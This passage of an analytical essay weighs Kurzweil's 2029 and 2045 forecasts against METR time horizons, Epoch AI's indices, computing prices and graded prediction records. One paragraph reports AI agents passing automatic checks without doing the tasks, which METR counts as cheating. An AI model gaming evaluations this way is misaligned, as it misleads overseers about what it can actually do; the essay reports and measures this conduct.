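where p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes people, and k how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also averages over very uneven results. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

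In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. They include these:

| System | Release | 50% time horizon in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

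From the first row to the last, the horizon grew 91-fold in 32 months, doubling about every five months.

### Where the line starts

A line fitted to all the models can be much steeper or shallower than that, depending on where it starts. METR gives doubling times for three periods. To reach a task that takes a person a month (167 working hours, or 10,020 minutes), the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 has to grow 31-fold, which is almost exactly five doublings. A one-year task of 2,000 hours needs eight and a half. Counting from November 2025 gives these dates:

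| Line fitted from | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month task | One-year task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the forecast date for the one-month task by 17 months, even though the results after 2024 are the same. The line from 2019 uses the most data, but its first points are models such as GPT-2, which METR measured only with its older set of tasks. The line from 2024 best reflects how developers now train models. It also leaves out a flat stretch in 2023, when GPT-4's November version scored 3.6 minutes, hardly more than its March version. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, recalls that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points. Its author accepts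 the faster rate but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

All these values predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, and the doubling time since 2023 is now 129 days. A reduction of that size delays a forecast by three to eight weeks, so it matters far less than the starting year.

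Later models should show which line is right, but so far they haven't. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she judged that forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had already reached half that horizon. For Opus 4.6's release date, the three lines imply horizons of 7 to 10 hours, less than the 12 that METR measured. But the measurement's confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is consistent with all three lines and, barely, with no progress since Opus 4.5.

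The interval is so wide because the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A one-month horizon is ten times that limit, so nobody could use those tasks to confirm that a system had reached it.

### Which tasks, and what counts as success

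METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons to differ by several powers of ten across all economically valuable work.

Even within software, the choice of tasks affects the trend. For the January estimates, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. With the old tasks, the middle line in the table would reach the one-month task in March 2028, six months later than with the new ones. METR considers the new set better and has no obvious reason to favor a steeper line, but it concedes that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks. Kurzweil's chart has the same weakness in its selection of machines.

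The long tasks matter most for extrapolation and have the worst data. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would shift a forecast by three and a half to eight months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time too.

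William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned time horizons as a unit of AI ability. In his reanalysis, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls in the easy range. Models have kept up the pace in the harder range, so this doesn't mean that the trend is about to slow. If anything, ability improved faster after early 2025 than the growth in horizons indicates.

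A forecaster also has to decide how reliable a system must be. If k in the formula is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so requiring 80 percent success delays every date by two doublings, or 6 to 13 months. Requiring 99 percent success adds 6.6 doublings, or about one and a half to three and a half years. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and any faulty tasks would strongly affect the result. It expects the trend at 99 percent to be similar, in which case the stricter requirement would delay the dates without changing the slope.

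Cheating causes the largest disagreement. An agent can sometimes satisfy the automatic check without doing the task, and reviewers have to decide how to count the run. Metavert reports that METR rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate in June 2026 was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. The model was four doublings short of the one-month mark by the first estimate and already past it by the second. METR did not consider either number robust. The stricter rule is the right one for a forecast about useful work, but it works only if reviewers catch the cheating.

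### Epoch's index and the pace of 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, so it does not depend on one set of tasks. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with 14 or 15 a year since 2024, so 2026 was roughly on trend.

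The index and the time horizon agree fairly well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is close to METR's line from 2023. The agreement is less reassuring because both measures rely mostly on tests that a computer can score. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress and found one on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers train models hardest in those fields because answers are easy to check, and Epoch cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

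Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such comparisons. Calling progress steady or accelerating requires a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement, like the degrees on a thermometer, and he argues that no measure of AI provides one. A line may still predict next year's score if the steps are unequal, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide what that score will mean.

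Figures for 2026 from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, look quite different. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the rates as about 15 points a year before and 29 after, and adds that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests yield ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

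The result depends largely on which models are included. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The data show a lasting acceleration only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Its progress could therefore double while the best public score from any company, which Epoch tracks, stayed on trend.

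The choice of period also matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. Kurzweil's critics could look up the price of an IBM 7090, but outsiders can't check METR's guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains, with justification, that the report "is missing too much".

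### Tests and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share METR's chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. METR rejects that reading too. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR also bases task lengths on contractors who start without background knowledge, so a two-hour task would take a new employee two hours, but someone who knows the project would need less time. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

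Naam tried to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates the horizon at 80 percent success to be about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the models' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured, since an expert may finish a task in a tenth of the time that METR's contractors need. Correcting for that difference would still leave the benchmark horizons three or four times as long.

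The size of the gap matters less for a forecast than whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, which at four months per doubling would delay every forecast date by about 20 months. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continued, the trend would lose most of its value for predicting useful work. But this is a few months of data from one company, and researchers may give the models harder problems as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down.

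METR has since tried to test less tidy work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented a new round of tests on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the results from MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially on a set that now includes much longer tasks. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers need this kind of skill to choose what to work on, so these failures count against using the coding trend to predict when research will be automated.

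### AI 2027 and curves that speed up

The lines above are all exponentials. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relies on a steeper curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. In one version of the forecast, the doubling time shrinks by 10 percent with each doubling. If the first takes 131 days, the second takes 118 and the third 106, and infinitely many fit into 1,310 days. The horizon would then become infinite in June 2029 if the first doubling starts in November 2025. This is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects for computing.

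For short extrapolations the choice of curve makes little difference, but it soon dominates the result:

| Task | Steady doubling every 131 days | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | December 2028 | January 2028 |
| One century (200,000 hours) | May 2031 | October 2028 |

An infinite horizon is less absurd than infinite computing power. Someone who can manage a year-long project can usually manage a two-year one, so at some point longer tasks may require no new skill. A machine with all human skills would then have an infinite horizon, which a plain exponential would never reach. Supporters of the steeper curve also expect AI to speed up AI research, much as Kurzweil expects computers to speed up computer design.

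However, the date depends almost entirely on the assumed percentage. If each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the last instead of 10, the horizon becomes infinite in 2033 instead of 2029. The starting horizon has no effect on that date. A system limited to five-minute tasks in November 2025 would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do five-hour tasks, which is hard to believe of any forecast based on what systems can do.

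METR found that an exponential fit its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or a straight line. It sees no slowdown, so it can't estimate the ceiling of an S-curve. Since then, trend lines with later starting dates have shown shorter doubling times, as they would if growth were hyperbolic. A single change of pace around 2024 would produce the same pattern, and there isn't yet enough data to distinguish the two.

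The forecasters now largely accept the criticism. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that extrapolating time horizons has "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about how far the trend should bend upwards. The method also still needs a threshold, even though it no longer relies on a comparison with the brain, and nobody knows what horizon an "Automated Coder" would have, or whether it would be finite. The update defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than do without it.

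They came to prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and they assume that its excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the excess doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The threshold is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the starting value is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR experiment found an uplift as low as 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound and which would push the date back to spring 2030.

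In the same update they judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, whereas Naam calculates that the scenario's curve overstates real-world horizons more than a hundredfold. These findings differ less than they seem to, because a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, and on a curve this steep a modest delay produces a gap of several doublings. Naam also compares the curve with work inside companies, which the curve was never meant to measure directly.

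The report on Anthropic changed their minds within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The most aggressive version of their August model had given that less than a 4 percent chance. They now expect that a system able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their methods still give different dates. An exponential fitted to reported uplift gives mid-2028, a simple extrapolation of the models' research judgement gives July or September 2027, and the full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50 percent, and worries that some people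 are treating a possibility as the expected course.

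## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Kurzweil published his formula for computing power in 2001, so it can be tested against the next 25 years of prices, which he could not have used to fit it. The formula predicts that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023 and 10^17 in 2026.

### Twenty-three years of prices

Kurzweil's 2024 book lists the machines that set records for price-performance, from Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939 to Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip of 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since *The Singularity Is Near*, points out that the last entry is two orders of magnitude below the forecast. The entry is 1.35 × 10^14 cps, about 80 times too low. The formula reaches that level at the start of 2017, so computing was six years behind the forecast. Inflation explains little of the gap, since a dollar bought less than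 twice as much in 2001 as in 2023.

The v5e is nearly 16 doublings above the formula's value for 2000, or about one doubling every year and a half. Kurzweil's double exponential predicted 22 doublings by 2023, and a simple exponential through his values for 1900 and 2000 predicts 11. The outcome lies between the two, slightly closer to the simple exponential.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, published in October 2010, Kurzweil (2010) extended his chart to 2008 and still described its growth as "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential". If he read the chart correctly, most of the shortfall arose after 2008.

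### One chip, several answers

The size of the shortfall depends on what counts as a calculation. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Neural networks can use such imprecise numbers, which chips process much faster. The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds for the H100, an AI chip that Epoch AI estimates cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming graphics card.

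| Chip and kind of calculation | Trillion per second | cps per $1,000 | Formula reaches this in |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 64-bit | 34 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2010 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 6.6 × 10^13 | 2016 |
| RTX 4090, 32-bit | 83 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 2016 |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit | 661 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 2019 |

The shortfall against the 2023 forecast ranges from 26-fold to almost 10,000-fold. The H100's 64-bit speed is lower than even the simple exponential predicts. At the other extreme, the gaming card offers three times as many 8-bit calculations per dollar as the v5e, so Kurzweil left out a machine that would have helped his case.

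He can also claim a closer match than any in the table, because his figures from 2000 on assume that computers can do neural-network calculations 100 times as fast as ordinary ones. Dividing the 2023 forecast by 100 leaves 10^14 for ordinary calculations, and the card's 32-bit speed is about half that. (The same division makes his figure for 2000 only 25 million, far below what a personal computer could then do.) On this reading, his forecast for ordinary calculations was nearly right, but the factor of 100 was too high, because the card does 8-bit calculations only eight times as fast as 32-bit ones. The factor affects his dates because his threshold for the brain counts neural-network calculations.

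Prices are uncertain too. Google did not sell the v5e, so any price for it is an estimate. Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and warns that this makes Google's chips look cheaper, because an outside buyer would have to pay more. The price can also be estimated from the rent, but that requires an assumption about how long the chip stays in use. At $2 an hour, a chip costs $8,000 over 4,000 hours and more than $52,000 over three years of continuous use. AI Impacts found that in 2015 cloud computing cost around a hundred times as much as other forms of computing. Switching between rental and purchase prices in a chart that year could have created or hidden the entire shortfall.

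### Ordinary processors and AI chips

Series that leave out specialised AI chips show a much sharper slowdown. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four long-run datasets, two of which are based partly on Moravec's data. Price-performance had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century, but at the rate seen from about 2011 to 2017, tenfold growth would take 10 to 16 years.

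Katja Grace (2017), who checked the recent figures for AI Impacts, estimated that price-performance was growing tenfold about every twelve years. She found the data very messy. She wrote that a chart covering fifteen orders of magnitude can still show the trend when some points are wrong by a factor of a thousand, but that such errors can easily hide a few years of progress. Her two best sources, the theoretical speeds of graphics processors and a popular benchmark, nevertheless agreed. At that pace, price-performance grew about threefold from 2011 to 2017, while Kurzweil's formula rises 60-fold.

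Blok's *Trends in Computing* (2011) tracks the prices of computer parts in local Canadian shops, with data up to January 2021. By then, processor speed per dollar was flat, memory per dollar was doubling only every four and a half years, and storage per dollar was falling. The pandemic may have distorted these estimates, which give most weight to the latest 18 months, but a buyer of ordinary computers would not have noticed any acceleration.

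AI chips did better. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the price-performance of graphics processors used for machine learning doubled every 2.1 years. In Epoch AI's newer series, which weights each chip by how much people spent on it, the computing an average dollar bought grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, which means it doubled every 1.7 years, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3. Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of 11 months in 2023.

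The gap is therefore still widening. Epoch AI weights each operation by its number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 32-bit one. Converting its figures to 8-bit calculations gives 7 × 10^13 cps per $1,000 of average spending in early 2023 and 1.75 × 10^14 at the end of 2025. The shortfall from the formula grew from a factor of about 170 to nearly 600. Even Google's TPU v6e, the best chip in Epoch AI's data, fell short by a factor of some 220 at the end of 2025.

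### Whether the updated charts keep the same measure

The investor Steve Jurvetson maintains the best-known update of Kurzweil's chart, which now covers 128 years and a 10^21-fold improvement. He plots only the leading machine of each period, so Nvidia's graphics processors replace Intel's processors from about 15 years ago, followed by chips built only for neural networks. One point, for a chip from the start-up Mythic, is a prediction for 2026, not a measurement.

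Kurzweil also plots the leading machines, but they are no longer of the same kind. The machines of 1960 or 1990 could run any program at the speed shown, whereas an AI chip reaches its peak 8-bit speed only on the kind of arithmetic that neural networks need. In 2005 Kurzweil treated the gain from specialised chips, up to a thousandfold, as an addition to his curve. The updated charts include that gain in the curve and still fall short of the formula. In 2016 Jurvetson thought Nvidia's Titan X, with 11 trillion calculations per second for $1,200, was exactly on the line, but the formula gives seven times as much for that year.

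Lower precision also can't keep adding to the trend. Chip makers went from 64 bits to 8 in three halvings, and three more would leave a single bit.

### How Kurzweil arrived at 86 percent

Kurzweil's reputation depends more on his claimed accuracy than on his formula. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the year 2009 in detail, and in January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of its predictions were wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, gives the combined share as 94.4 percent.

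By October, Kurzweil had found 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent. If he did not change his earlier grades, he graded only 25 of the 39 additional predictions, or 64 percent, as entirely or essentially correct.

Kurzweil awarded himself the 86 percent score in 2010. It covers one book and one target year, and excludes his predictions for 2019 and later. Reports soon left out these limits. An article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted around the end of 2012 described the 147 predictions as ones Kurzweil had made since the 1990s. The programmer Dan Luu notes in a review of futurists' records that Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, wrote the same. In March 2026 RIA Novosti reported that, according to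 Kurzweil, his forecasts come true with 86 percent accuracy, without giving the number of predictions or a date.

### How wording and grading change the score

Rennie's main complaint was that Kurzweil's predictions can be interpreted loosely enough to fit what happened. In 2005 Kurzweil said computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be so small that people would wear them. If he meant it literally, he was wrong. If he meant that phones would take over some of the work of computers, much of his audience already had such phones in 2005.

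Kurzweil also predicted that in 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and that people would commonly wear them in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as true because people carried phones in shirt pockets and clipped music players to their blouses. A grader could instead separate the safe claim about sizes and shapes, which came true, from the risky claim about wearing computers, which did not, or could count rings, earrings and wristwatches as separate failures. The prediction could therefore receive anything from full marks to almost none, depending on how the grader divides it.

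Kurzweil uses the word "common" similarly loosely. He defends his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, though his own essay cites analysts who expected one important type to reach only 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015. When he discusses his prediction of displays that project images into the eye, he points out that he never said they would be common.

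The grade "essentially correct" is also a problem. Kurzweil gave it in 2010 to predictions he expected to come true soon, so he was using new forecasts to grade old ones. Some latitude is reasonable, because he had made his predictions by decade. Gizmodo's *Can Ray Kurzweil’s Rosy Predictions Stand Up To Fact-Checking?* cites a Newsweek check that found he had expected the top supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second, when the actual one had just passed one quadrillion. IBM's Sequoia reached a peak of 20 quadrillion in 2012, so his prediction was three years early. He had also predicted a trillion-dollar company for 2009, and Apple became one in 2018. A grader who allows three years but not nine would count the supercomputer prediction as correct and the company prediction as wrong. Kurzweil defended the supercomputer prediction by counting all of Google's machines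 together as one supercomputer.

Kurzweil accused Newsweek of selection bias for listing three correct predictions and a larger number of false ones. The complaint was fair, and the way to answer it is to grade every prediction. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised volunteers from the forum LessWrong to do this. They divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and graded them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports the results and those of a second round in 2020, which covered 105 statements about 2019.

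| Target year and grader | Statements | True | False | Undecided or partly true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| 2009, volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| 2019, volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% | 9% |

The volunteers' grades are better evidence than Kurzweil's own, because the volunteers did not select the predictions by outcome and a forum devoted partly to the future of AI is unlikely to be hostile to him. They also found that many of the predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, which suggests that he was often right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. If change happens at two-thirds of the speed he expects, a ten-year forecast comes true five years late and a twenty-year forecast ten years late. That would explain why the 2019 predictions did worse.

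Even 42 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil gets much credit for writing in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but Rennie points out that the French had almost three million terminals for such tasks by 1987. To measure Kurzweil's skill, someone would have to compare his score with that of forecasts that simply extended the trends existing in 1999, and nobody has done so.

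### Whether progress as a whole has sped up

The law of accelerating returns covers more than computers, so the wider economy should show some acceleration. *Halfway to the Singularity* tests this with US productivity, which in principle reflects every useful innovation in proportion to its economic importance. Productivity rose 112 percent from 1950 to 1984 but only 73 percent from 1985 to 2019. It rose 36 percent from 1990 to 2004 and 18 percent from 2005 to 2019. The essay's claim that growth was slower in the later of any two successive periods is too strong, since the essay also describes a revival that began in the late 1990s, but the long decline in growth is clear. Kurzweil could object that productivity figures miss much of the value of free or rapidly improving digital products, though they would have to miss more and more of it over time to turn the decline into an acceleration.

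Nordhaus, whose data on computing costs support part of Kurzweil's chart, published a more direct test in 2021. He reasoned that cheap computing can speed up the whole economy in two ways. Consumers can shift their spending towards information products, whose productivity grows fastest, or firms can replace workers with computers, whose number they can increase without limit. Both require information to substitute easily for other things. If it doesn't, the slow-growing sectors take up a growing share of the economy and hold back growth.

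He derived seven signs that such a takeoff was approaching, and the data contradicted five of them. Productivity growth, for example, was not rising. The data did show the other two, capital's growing share of income and information technology's growing share of capital, but at the rates he observed, both would need about a century to reach the levels his model requires. His data predate the boom in generative AI, and growth could stay slow until machines can replace most workers and then rise quickly. The tests are therefore stronger evidence against the acceleration that Kurzweil describes as already under way than against a future one.

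Quiggin raised a similar question in a 2005 blog post, *The singularity and the knife-edge*. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, people may do much the same things with it at almost no cost. Computing's share of the economy would then shrink to nothing, and growth would slow. Alternatively, digital methods may take over one industry after another, as they had in communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990.

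Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people buy more computing when its price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is ε and the price is P, total spending on computing is proportional to

P^(1 − ε).

If the price halves every two years for twenty years, it falls by a factor of 1,024. Over that period, spending quadruples if the elasticity of demand is 1.2 and drops to a quarter if it is 0.8. Spending stays the same only if the elasticity is exactly 1, which is why Quiggin called steady growth a knife-edge. He guessed that the true value was slightly above 1.

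In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* (2005), Quiggin suggested that the elasticity might stay close to 1 because many problems resemble weather forecasting, where each further improvement of the same size needs several times as much computing. He called such problems polynomial, and a reader pointed out that exponentially cheaper computing makes polynomial problems easy to solve. Quiggin conceded the mistake, but his suggestion still works for problems whose difficulty grows exponentially.

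Quiggin reissued the review in October 2026 because he thought it already contained the analysis that economists now need for AI. Epoch AI's data allow a rough check. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, and quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion in constant dollars. Spending would rise like this if demand were highly elastic, but most of the increase probably reflects a new use for chips and hopes of future profit, not a response to lower prices. If the profits don't come, spending could fall even as prices keep dropping.

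### Where the 2029 forecast stands

By December 2026, some newspapers were treating the forecast for 2029 as almost fulfilled. Ta Nea's *Τι μορφή θα έχει η AI το 2029;* (2026) describes it as coming true with mathematical precision, and also states that the law of accelerating returns doubles the power of technology every two decades. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint from Popular Mechanics, writes that Kurzweil tied human-level AI to a trillion operations per second. Kurzweil's actual thresholds are at least a hundred times higher, and his formula puts $1,000 of computing past a trillion operations per second in 2010.

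Whether the forecast has come true depends first on which test is used. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with Mitch Kapor has the strictest written rules. Each of three judges talks for two hours with each of four candidates, three people and one machine. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Kapor bet against the machine because he thought the judges would recognize one that had no body or lifetime of human experience.

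Machines have already passed the Turing test under easier rules. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once and then say which was which. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character, but only 36 percent of the time otherwise. The Kapor rules are much more demanding because the machine must talk for two hours with a judge who is looking for mistakes. No machine is known to have passed under those rules, and the bet remains open until the end of 2029.

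Kurzweil now describes a harder standard than either test. RIA Novosti quotes him as saying that the Turing test is only the beginning, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer that can do everything a person can, better and faster. METR's tests of current systems' judgement showed that they do not meet that standard.

Other forecasters' dates also vary with the definition. In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count as the latter, a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and have the robotic skill to assemble a model car. Kurzweil's date falls between the two.

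*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as a system better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The definitions alone can't explain the two-decade difference from Metaculus, because Metaculus requires physical skills and the institute does not.

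Kurzweil's forecasts look better when compared with those of his contemporaries. He recalls that when he first gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI, Stanford held a conference whose participants expected it to take about a hundred years. If his recollection is accurate, opinion has since moved much closer to his forecast.

### Where the 2045 forecast stands

Kurzweil's arithmetic for 2045 holds up worse than his arithmetic for 2029. It requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps by the mid-2040s. *Halfway to the Singularity* projects 10^15 or 10^16, and 10^19 at most. Its central range is too pessimistic, because it implies that price-performance will double only every three and a half to seven and a half years from the v5e onwards. But even at Epoch AI's recent rate, $1,000 would buy about 10^18 cps in 2045, a hundred million times less than Kurzweil needed.

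Kurzweil could drop the arithmetic and keep the 2045 date, because his 2024 book defines the Singularity as a merger between brains and computers. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, he expects this to happen through brain-computer interfaces in the 2030s, mainly using nanobots. *Halfway to the Singularity* puts the requirement at a few million to a few tens of millions of channels. Neuralink's first human implant, in 2024, had 1,024 electrodes, so reaching a million channels by 2045 would take ten doublings, or one about every two years. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, ten doublings would take until the 2090s. A new method such as nanobots could break the trend, but nobody has yet sent a nanobot into a brain to read its signals.

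Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have both said that the Singularity has begun. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, rejects the claim and adds that nobody knows what the word means. His second point weakens his first, but it is a real problem for Kurzweil's forecast, because without an agreed test, supporters could declare success in 2045 almost whatever happens.

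### Whether a correct date would vindicate the method

If a machine won the bet in 2029, Kurzweil's forecast would be impressive, because he named the date thirty years ahead. Someone in 1999 who picked a year at random from the next hundred would have had only a 5 percent chance of coming within two years of the right one.

Other people also forecast when machines would match or exceed human intelligence. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Moravec expected human-like machines in the 2020s. When many people forecast the same event, some will be right by luck, and singling out the one who was right is another form of data selection. Moravec and Kurzweil both extrapolated computing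 prices, so a human-level machine in 2029 would support their shared idea that cheap computing leads to AI within decades, but it would not show that Kurzweil's curve was correct.

The assumptions behind the 2029 date test Kurzweil's method more directly than the date itself, and several have already failed. Computing power per dollar fell about a hundredfold short of his curve, and the software was developed without the brain scans he expected it to be based on. The systems closest to winning the bet run in data centres and cost many millions of dollars to train, so larger budgets have made up for the shortfall in computing power per dollar. His forecast assumed neither the shortfall nor the larger budgets, so if the date turns out right, it will be partly because these two errors cancelled out.

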